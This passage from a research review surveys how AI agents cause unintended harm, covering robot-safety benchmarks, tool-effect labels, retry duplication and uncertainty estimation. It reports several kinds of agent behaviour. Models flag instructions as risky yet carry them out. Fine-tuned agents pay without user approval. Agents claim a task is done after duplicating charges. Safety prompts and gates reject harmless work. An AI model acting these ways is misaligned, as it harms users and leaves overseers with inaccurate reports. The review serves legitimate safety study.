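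| Model | Called risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

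Ten of the twelve agents labelled more than 87% of the instructions risky. But when they controlled the robot, the twelve together refused in only 27.3% of episodes and caused harm in 37.4%. In the remaining episodes they failed at the task, which is why Qwen3-VL-235B's harm rate is so low.

These figures set a minimum for how often a model carried out an instruction it would have called risky. GPT-6 Astra judged 30 of the 273 instructions to be free of risk and caused harm in 107 episodes. Even if all 30 led to harm, at least 77 harmful episodes came from instructions it had called risky. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from OpenAI, the same calculation gives at least 161 of 173 harmful episodes. In most of these episodes, the models seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it.

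Chang and colleagues asked the risk question only about hazardous instructions, so a model could score perfectly by answering yes every time. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, included harmless instructions in a small experiment with GPT-6 Astra on a real, low-cost robot arm. The three hazardous tasks were to put a knife in a toy basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl and chocolate on a cat's plate. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover asked it about the same instructions and camera images, it declined all 15, and it agreed to all 15 harmless versions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. The model's answers therefore distinguish dangerous from harmless requests, at least where the danger is obvious. With so few trials, the true rate at which it declines hazardous requests when asked could be as low as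 80%.

LBJ-Bench includes both harm that the instruction asks for and harm that is a side effect. In 27 scenes the instruction states the harm, for example by telling the robot to place a knife on a baby. In another 34 the request is ordinary and only the image shows the danger, much as in the rug example. Agents caused harm in 49.7% of episodes when only the image showed the danger, compared with 25.2% when the instruction stated the harm. For Claude Fable 5.2 the figures were 42.2% and 9.9%.

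### What the agents overlooked

The agents wrote a short note after choosing each set of actions. Chang and colleagues used these notes to sort all 1,224 harmful episodes into four types.

| Failure type | Share | What the agent's notes contain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48.7% | No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard |
| Reasoning | 26.2% | A correct mention but no sign of danger ("set it just left of the baby") |
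| Alignment | 16.3% | An awareness of danger ("keep a safe gap from the flame"), but the agent goes ahead |
| Perception | 8.7% | A mistake about the victim or hazard, such as that a lit stove is off |

Perception failures are false premises. Attention and reasoning failures count as unused knowledge if the same model recognises the danger when asked.

The alignment group is more mixed. Claude Fable 5.2, which refused often, had 67.6% of its harmful episodes in this group. In one, it set medicine down beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which avoids a collision but leaves the baby able to swallow the medicine. GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat when closing the microwave, but hit the cat anyway. It evidently knew that a door can hurt a cat but failed to predict or control its own movement correctly.

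The majority verdict of three annotators matched these labels in 98 of 100 sampled episodes. But the notes, like the coding agents' explanations, are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because the agent writes them after choosing its actions.

Poisoning was the hardest category. In 25 scenes the robot had to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents refused in 6.7% of these episodes and caused harm in 61.1%. The harm rate was 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 74.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 60.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. None of the three caused harm in the heat-contact scenes. Poisoning accounts for about two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's harmful episodes and nearly four fifths of Claude Fable 5.2's. Excluding the poisoning scenes, their overall harm rates would be about 18% and 8%.

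A closed bottle next to a sandwich hasn't hurt anyone yet, so it is debatable whether this is as serious as a burn. But the three annotators judged every hazardous instruction in the benchmark to be a real danger, and GPT-6 Astra's own ratings seem to match theirs in many of these cases. The model caused harm in 71 poisoning episodes but rated only 30 instructions in the whole benchmark as safe, so at least 41 of the 71 involved an instruction it had rated as risky. The delay probably contributes to these failures, because the harm comes later, when somebody opens the bottle, and nothing about the robot's own movement looks dangerous.

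Agents also paid less attention to objects than to living things. When no person or animal was at risk, 70.0% of the harmful episodes were attention failures, compared with 15–17% when the victim was a baby or kitten.

### Why the knowledge goes unused

An agent controlling a robot may not recognise what it is handling. Sun and colleagues tested this in seven recent models with RoboHarm, a set of five tasks. One instruction was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air and might explode. Another was to put a "black brick", which was a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when controlling a simulated robot.

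In one version, the robot's prompt listed the objects, so the models knew that the can held compressed air. They still never refused when controlling the robot, with either the can or the power bank. When a text prompt described the same robot and objects and asked only for a plan, the models refused in 51 of 70 samples with the can and 68 of 70 with the power bank. Failure to identify the objects can't explain that gap.

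The results also held on a real robot, where six models directed the gripper's position and refused in 18% of 612 trials. The models put the can on the burner, or tried to, in 174 runs, and none of the transcripts contains any reference to pressure, explosion or flammability.

Models do misidentify objects. GPT-6 Sol, for example, described a baby doll as a white bag. Sun and colleagues call perception failure the most common pattern in their real-robot transcripts, whereas it was the rarest in LBJ-Bench. The real camera images may have been harder to interpret, but the failure categories also differ. Chang and colleagues added attention failure as a separate type, and some of those episodes might otherwise have counted as perception failures.

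Grover blames the control loop. The software prompts the model to work toward the user's goal and repeatedly requests the next motion. The model may give up only if the goal cannot be achieved. Across 464 calls, 95% of the model's notes and reasoning summaries mentioned grasping and only three mentioned the harm. In one of those three, the model wrote that it had to consider safety and dosage before proceeding, then moved on. Grover's explanation is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in LBJ-Bench had a "refuse" command and seldom used it. Grover also did not test a different loop.

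Whether a model refuses a harmful request may also depend on the form of the answer. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. Both requests in a pair were for the same thing, but one called for a written answer and the other for a point or box marking a location in the image, which a robot could use as a target. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes than for written answers, depending on the type of harm. On requests adapted from a robot safety benchmark, it fell from 43.8% to 12.7%.

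Shayegani and colleagues then trained one model further on safety examples. When the examples had only written answers, the model refused even fewer requests for coordinates than before, while examples with coordinate answers made it refuse more requests for both text and coordinates. Training a model to refuse in words apparently doesn't carry over well to other kinds of output, and motion commands are one of those kinds. The requests in this study openly asked for harm, though, so the results are evidence about refusal, not about foreseeing side effects.

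Reminders help to some extent, as they should if agents know about a hazard but don't think of it. Chang and colleagues' normal prompt told agents that everything in the images was real. Adding that people, babies and animals were living beings and not dolls or toys raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The reminder may have worked partly by correcting a false premise, since agents without any such statement often called the baby a doll. Having agents write brief reasoning before acting did not help, with harm at 41.0% compared with 39.5% without it.

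Grover's remedy is to ask the model whether the task is safe before the robot moves, and to stop if the answer is no. This would have prevented all 15 of his hazardous trials, including the four that the robot completed. However, he tested it on recorded images, and a single check at the start can't catch a hazard that appears halfway through. Agents rarely catch those hazards themselves. In LBJ-Bench, 88% of safety refusals came before the arm moved.

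Pushing a model to be careful can also make it refuse harmless work. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, tested a safety prompt with GPT-4, a much older model. The planner rejected 85% of unsafe household instructions but also up to 40% of safe ones.

### Safe steps and safe plans

The robot experiments mostly test whether an agent will decline a single dangerous task, but many household tasks can be done safely if the agent deals with the hazards on the way. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models do this, using written descriptions of rooms instead of images so that models could not misread a camera view. The nine models tested were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Newer models, including the strongest ones in LBJ-Bench, may well do better.

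In one part of the benchmark, the models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a stove burner that is still hot. In the other, they wrote complete plans for 243 tasks in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. To microwave a potato, for instance, a model might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave and pick a plate that isn't metal. Every task had at least one safe solution.

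| Model | Unsafe single actions recognised | Plans that completed the task | Plans that completed it safely | Safely, with the best assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 93.4% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 83.1% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The assistance consisted of written safety guidelines, example plans that avoid hazards and, for Gemini and Claude, a second pass in which the model checked its own plan for hazards and revised it.

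A plan gives a model several chances to miss a hazard, which explains some of the gap between its results on single actions and on plans. If the models met 12 independent hazards and avoided each one as reliably as they recognise a single unsafe action, Qwen3-32B would produce a hazard-free plan $0.918^{12}$, or 36%, of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro $0.992^{12}$, or 91%. Without assistance, 28% of Qwen's plans and 37% of Gemini's were actually hazard-free, whether or not they completed the task. This is only a rough check, because real hazards aren't independent and a plan may not meet all 12. Still, the number of hazards could account for most of Qwen's shortfall but not most of Gemini's.

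Unused knowledge could explain the rest, but so could not knowing what counts as a hazard. About seven of the 12 hazards in a typical room concern the state in which the agent leaves it, and an open cabinet is one of them. A model can know that its plan leaves a cabinet open without knowing that this counts against it. Guidelines alone raised Gemini's safe completion from 35.8% to 67.5%, perhaps partly because the model learned the rules from them.

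### VLAs give no sign of knowing

The VLA results should be interpreted separately. The five released VLAs that Chang and colleagues tested had learned at most 40 short tasks with about 70 distinct words, and most of the objects and victims in LBJ-Bench were absent from that training. A VLA can't refuse in words, so Chang and colleagues counted staying still as refusal. Only OpenVLA did this, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, but it also completed none of the safe tasks.

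The released VLAs caused harm in only 1% to 21% of episodes, mainly because they failed at nearly everything. To see how more skill would affect harm, Chang and colleagues trained three of them on 540 demonstrations of similar tasks with the same kinds of objects but no hazards. For $\pi_{0.5}$, completion of the safe tasks doubled from 19.4% to 38.9%, and harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. Harm also rose for the other two.

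Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, found the same pattern with matched pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair require almost the same movement, but only one is dangerous. In one example, the robot hands a baby either a toy or a knife. Four VLAs learned only from safe demonstrations, and as they got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, with a mannequin as the baby, the VLA $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For handing the baby an object, the figures were 89% and 82%.

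For familiar household objects, large general models mostly have relevant knowledge that they don't use, while the behaviour of VLAs gives no sign that they represent the hazard. It is harder to tell whether VLAs lack the knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that robot training suppresses or bypasses it, and note that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, recognised many of their hazards. But that model is separate from $\pi_0$, so its success is little evidence that $\pi_0$ has the same knowledge.

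Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs' general knowledge more directly in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*. They had each VLA answer questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures, which requires little motor skill. Most models did well on colour, and many on shape, but they were close to chance on topics such as an object's condition, traffic signs and living things. Yet simple classifiers trained on activations from the models' middle layers could often predict the right answer better than chance. Classifiers trained on the layers that produce the action did less well. Some relevant information therefore survives robot training without guiding the robot's actions. However, the questions weren't about hazards, and a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

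Asking a vision-language-action model about a risk may not reveal whether it recognises that risk. In examples from *PriorVLA* (2026), a model gave unreadable answers to questions about images after full robot training.

Training can teach VLAs to retreat from dangerous tasks. When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of this to the training data, $\pi_0$'s completion of dangerous tasks on the real robot fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and its completion of safe tasks didn't drop. But they generated the demonstrations from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look or sound alike. The model may have learned which scenes and words go with retreating, which wouldn't help with a new kind of hazard.

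Another approach is to simulate damage, which LBJ-Bench's simulator does not do. In *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever force, temperature or contact with liquid exceeds the object's threshold. Nvidia's VLA GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%. Much of this damage probably comes from rough handling rather than ignorance of what a microwave is. When Balaji and colleagues trained a robot controller from scratch to put down a plate, it succeeded safely more than 80% of the time if they penalised damage, and almost never if they rewarded only the task. People still have to set the thresholds for each object, so a robot trained this way learns only about the kinds of damage that somebody thought to include.

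## Labels that tell an agent what a tool does

The effects of a software tool are easier to specify in advance than damage to household objects, because the person who wrote the tool usually knows what it changes. Agents rarely get this information. A language model normally sees a tool's name, a short description and its parameters, none of which has to mention effects. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined 128 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models call tools. Some of the functions delete files, send messages or book flights, but none of the descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays.

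### What a label can state

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) assigns every tool one of four effects and sets a rule for each effect.

| Effect | What the call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
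| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients may read the email and the sender can't undo that. The label depends on the consequences of a call, including those outside the system that carries it out.

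A label can also state whether a call is idempotent, meaning that making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. This is independent of whether the call is destructive. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, since a second cancellation changes nothing. Creating a calendar event is an ordinary write, but a second call creates a second event.

The last part of the label lists the resources the call reads and writes. For example, `update_event` with the ID 42 reads and writes `event:42`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, which means every event. A program can infer from this that the update makes an earlier search out of date, or that updates to two different events don't interfere.

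With these labels, a program can check a recorded run for safety without a human or AI judge. It replays the calls and checks that the user approved every destructive call, that the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and that it read the relevant state before each write.

### A habit of asking that stays with familiar tools

Kovalenko and Redchych built these labels into EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. They fine-tuned several small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 correct runs in the office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. They instructed the model in the prompt to confirm before any irreversible action, but in most versions it never saw the labels. The surrounding software used them, for instance to order the model's calls and score its runs.

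They then tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools that share no names or arguments with the office tools. A scripted user approved the models' proposals. A model succeeded at a task only if it reached the goal, changed nothing unrelated and broke none of the safety rules.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success, office | Success, shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
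| Fine-tuned on all the data | 99.4% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Fine-tuned without examples of needless refusal | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with labels shown and some tools renamed | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| The same as the 24-call version, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of office task in the training data. The original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and the version trained on all the data made none. On eight new kinds of office task, average success was 57% before fine-tuning and 58% after. In the shop, however, the fine-tuned models completed more tasks but asked for approval less often than the original. They paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. If the user then objected to the wording of the reply, a model might pay again.

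Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the results, because the version with 64 unconfirmed calls had the same office training as the one with 24. The two differed only in 1,500 of the public examples. From those examples, the first version learned when a tool doesn't fit a request, and they seem to have made it readier to act whenever one does.

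Showing the labels helped only a little. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance, and the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. This version also renamed the office tools in a third of the office runs, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the labels and the renaming.

The original model nearly always requested confirmation before paying, so it could evidently recognise a payment as something to confirm. Fine-tuning probably left that ability unused rather than erasing it, but nobody checked by asking the fine-tuned models whether a payment can be undone.

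Three other small models showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning, their unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. These comparisons are weaker evidence because before fine-tuning the models completed only 8% to 14% of the shopping tasks, and so had few chances to pay without permission.

### Labels from the maker of the tool

Agents usually get such labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them find and call tools on other people's servers. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect), and whether it interacts with anything outside its own system. If the server omits the hints, they default to the worst case, a tool that makes destructive changes, isn't idempotent and reaches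 outside its system. The client, the program that connects the agent to the server, can use the hints to decide when to ask the user. For example, it might allow a read-only call but show a warning before a destructive one.

Nobody checks whether the hints are true. A server can mark a tool as read-only and delete your files anyway, as the project acknowledges in its own review (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the hints were still a proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

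Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints for 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry. Of these tools, 74% have at least one hint, but a single publisher supplies 45% of all the tools and fills in all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47% have no hints.

The destructive hint appears on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a meaningful destructive hint, and 3.1% are marked destructive. A tool that only reads needs no such hint, so the other 87% aren't necessarily badly labelled. About a third of tools leave the hint out, and a client that follows the defaults should treat them as destructive unless they are marked read-only. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show how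 many of the hints are correct.

Even a correct hint leaves out a lot. Trofimov and Novikov list what a program needs to know to recover from a failed task, such as how to check whether a call took effect and which other call would compensate for it. The four hints cover none of this fully. They also describe the tool in general, not the particular call. A destructive hint on the call that deleted PocketOS's storage volume would have been accurate and might have triggered a request for approval, but it would not have shown that customers were using the volume.

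### Labels from running the tool

If the maker supplies no label, someone can run the tool and compare the state before and after. Kovalenko and Redchych did this in CAREFUL-Bench, released in November 2026, for all 128 functions in the leaderboard's simulated services. They called each function from many starting states. They classed a function as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as idempotent if repeating the call never changed anything further. They also recorded which parts of the state changed.

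Some of the results are hard to guess from a function's description. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt fails harmlessly. Moving into a named folder is also idempotent, but moving up to the parent folder isn't, because each call goes up another level.

Comparing states can't settle which writes are destructive, because that is a judgement about consequences. Four annotators labelled the 49 writes independently: the two human authors and two Claude models. They agreed unanimously on 38. On three functions the humans disagreed with the models:

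- Overwriting a file's contents: the models called this destructive and the humans did not.
- Removing an empty folder: the humans called this destructive and the models did not.
- Filing a support ticket: the models called this destructive, since it reaches the support staff, and the humans did not.

Kovalenko and Redchych settled these cases by labeling a function destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive functions. One of these is `mv`, the command that moves a file. Kovalenko and Redchych had earlier labeled `mv` destructive by hand and cited that label as an example of how error-prone hand labeling is, but it returned to the list because one annotator labeled it destructive.

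The results depend heavily on what is labeled destructive. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one author's labels and 201 by the final labels. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the labels seem good enough for comparing models, but a count of destructive calls means little unless we know whose labels it uses.

Comparing states also misses any effect that the simulator doesn't represent, just as the rug robot's two recorded positions can't show a dirty rug. In the simulated travel service, contacting customer support changes nothing, and in the trading service, placing an order doesn't reduce the account balance. People had to judge such cases by hand.

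### Models that see the labels and ignore them

Kovalenko and Redchych then added the labels, written in MCP's vocabulary, to the function descriptions and reran eight models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The labels made no measurable difference. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five, and no model's success rate changed significantly. The prompt didn't tell the models to use the labels, and doing so might have helped. Larger models might also have responded differently.

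The models almost never requested permission in any version of the test. In one version, a scripted user answered their questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's approval for every such call. Most of the models' questions were requests for clarification.

These results suggest that a label is more useful in the software around the model than in the model's prompt. If the label is correct, a client that blocks destructive calls until the user approves them works regardless of the model's habits.

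### When the agent can't tell whether a call worked

A label that marks a call as non-idempotent warns the agent not to repeat it. But the agent may have good reason to repeat a call that seems to have failed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services such as payments, email and software deployment. Nine models carried out tasks in which a write timed out, returned an error or otherwise went wrong, and a hidden record showed what had actually happened.

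If the write had already taken effect and only the reply was lost, the agent could look up the result. The six strongest models did this reliably and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. They did much worse when the first request was still on its way. Suppose an agent asks to charge a customer at 12:00:00 and gets no reply. It lists the customer's charges, finds none and sends the request again at 12:00:30. At 12:01:30 the original request goes through, and the customer has paid twice. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of such episodes, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

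In another type of episode, the network delivered a single request twice, and the action happened twice in 74% of cases. These repeats were not the agents' mistakes, because an agent that sent one request and received a normal confirmation had no reason to suspect anything.

The late requests are an example of a false premise. The agents checked first because they knew a second charge would be a problem, but they were wrong about the state of the first request. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. While the first request is on its way, the agent can observe only what it would if the request had been lost. An agent that always resends a lost request, as it must to finish the task, will therefore also resend a late one, unless it knows the longest possible delay and can wait that long.

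When delays vary a lot, waiting takes a long time and doesn't prevent every duplicate. In a test with delays of up to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking took 50 simulated minutes on average and still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes.

Idempotency keys work much better. The agent attaches a unique code to its request, and if it sends the request again with the same code, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the agents used one in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Software that assigns one key to each intended action would prevent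 this.

With an idempotency key, an agent can safely retry a request without knowing what happened to the first one. Developers can use MCP's idempotent hint to mark repeated calls to a tool as safe, but not to indicate that the tool accepts a key.

Users can't rely on agents to report duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task. Agents duplicated fewer writes when the service gave them no way to look up the result (13%, compared with about 30% for non-idempotent writes they could look up). When they couldn't look up the result, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer.

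### Blocking calls that have no way back

An engineer can label a call by how someone would undo it, instead of as destructive or not. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks for a way to undo an agent's call before allowing it. The gate relies on a catalogue in which a person has assigned every tool that changes something to one or more of five tiers.

| Tier | Way back | Score |
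|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses the call | $w$ |
| 2 | The call can be reversed while a stated condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Another call makes up for it at some cost | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ |
| 4 | None, because the call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| 5 | None, because the call reaches the outside world | 0 |

Here $w$ is the cataloguer's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and the loss measures the cost of the remedy. If undoing a call takes several steps, the call gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose an airline passenger can change a flight back by paying a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the change scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the gate allows it. Raising the loss to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.76, so the gate blocks the change.

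Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, most models did worse, and the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

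In the shop, the gate most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers often want. A permanent change isn't necessarily a side effect, and a gate that checks only reversibility doesn't account for whether the user asked for the change.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the catalogue. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues switched off every tier except the first, which contains no airline tools, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. For this model, working out how to undo changes apparently did no better than refusing almost all of them. The score measures completed tasks, not prevented damage, so the gate might still have prevented harm, but nobody has shown that it did.

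Someone also has to write the catalogue and keep it up to date. Kang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and didn't measure how long it took. A language model can draft entries for new tools, but in their design a person must approve each draft before it counts. The gate blocks a harmless call if the catalogue lists no remedy for it, and may let a harmful call through if the entry lists a remedy but omits a permanent effect.

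### Labels that are wrong, or true only in some states

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give an idea of how reliable such a catalogue is. With help from AI, they drafted labels for 536 MCP tools on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". They could compare the labels for 481 of the tools with the makers' own MCP hints, and 118 disagreed. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the hints can't express the middle step, which covers changes that can be made up for at a known cost.

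Sufi then reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were for effects harder to undo than the draft had indicated. Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether someone outside might have seen the change. In one case, the AI system wrongly rated a browser's search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option that makes it write a file.

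A finer scale didn't reduce interruptions either. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their gate would have stopped to prompt the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Some of the gate's prompts came from an extra rule about sending data outside after the agent had read something.

Their experiments on undoing changes reveal a more basic problem. The same label can be true in one state and false in another. For example, no single label for "close tab" covers every case. When they reopened a closed tab in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, text from an ordinary text box came back. In Safari it didn't, unless the page itself had saved the text. In a rich-text editor with no saving of its own, the text was lost in all three browsers.

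Waghmare and Sufi also tested a label that seems safe. They had labelled committing in Git, which saves a version of a project, as fully restorable because Git has a documented way to undo a commit. The undo usually worked, but if the agent made the commit while a merge of two versions was in progress, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge. An agent that relied on the label would have wrongly assumed that this commit could be fully undone.

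Other people's work can also make a label false after the agent has acted. When a colleague added another commit on top of the agent's, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. When someone had added a row to a database table that the agent created, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. The test software prevented both losses with simple checks for changes made since the agent's action. If it found any, it left everything as it was.

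## Measuring the agent's uncertainty before it acts

A label helps only if somebody has described the tool. An agent facing an unfamiliar object or an undocumented tool has to rely on its own predictions, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how far to trust those predictions.

Most of this research predicts whether the agent will complete its task, not whether it will damage something in the process. In Balaji and colleagues' microwave test, a perfect detector of task failure would not have flagged the 88% of attempts in which the robot opened the door but caused damage.

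### Disagreement among several models

The standard tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models should agree when the training data determine the answer, but they may give different answers when the data leave it open.

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, it is $H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. If $M$ models give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar{p}$, then

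$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions estimates the part due to chance, and subtracting it from the total leaves the part due to disagreement between the models.

Suppose a robot is about to push an object, and five models each predict the probability that it will stay intact.

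| Predictions | Total (bits) | Average of the members (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.58 from all five | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.99 from all five | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, 0.58, so the average alone can't distinguish them. When the models split three to two, each predicts with fairly high confidence, and a few trials with similar objects could show which ones are right. If all five predict 0.58 and the result really is close to a coin toss, the uncertainty is aleatoric and trials won't reduce it.

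### When all the models share the same gap

The bottom row of the table is the most dangerous because all five models can agree and be wrong. They are right if the object is a rubber ball, but they would give the same answer about a thin glass vase if none of them represented fragility. This could happen if their training data contained only wooden blocks and tins, so that every model learned that objects survive a push. The agent would then measure zero epistemic uncertainty and almost zero total uncertainty, push the vase, and break it. These measurements are the same for the vase as for the ball, and adding a thousand models with the same gap would not change them.

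The formula detects missing knowledge only where it makes the models disagree. Models that share training data, design and features may well have the same gaps. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that separately trained networks often converge on similar functions in practice. The robot studies discussed below don't deliberately test an ensemble on a property that all its members fail to represent, so they can't show how common this problem is.

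An agent should therefore treat low disagreement as evidence of safety only if the training data included things that could break and recorded whether they did. As with the rug, a detector of unfamiliar images may still flag the vase, but not if the vase looks like a familiar tin.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

An uncertainty score has to pass some threshold before the agent stops. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from calibration cases, which engineers hold back from training. They compute the score for each of $n$ cases, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the $k$-th, where

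$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. With 19 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores.

A new case's score is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, even if the score is a poor measure of uncertainty. The new score joins 19 others, and if nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two places, which happens 2 times in 20.

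This calibration requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in with the calibration cases would not change any probabilities. A new domain breaks this assumption, so the 10% figure is no longer reliable. If engineers calibrate a robot on tins and then give it glassware, nearly all the new scores may be above the threshold, so that the robot keeps stopping, or below it, so that the robot almost never stops.

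The guarantee also covers only the kind of case in the calibration set. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on successful runs in familiar conditions, as is common for robots, and state that their guarantee applies only to such runs. It limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch any given share of failures. A detector that scored every run at random could meet the same guarantee with a 10% limit on false alarms and still miss about nine failures in ten.

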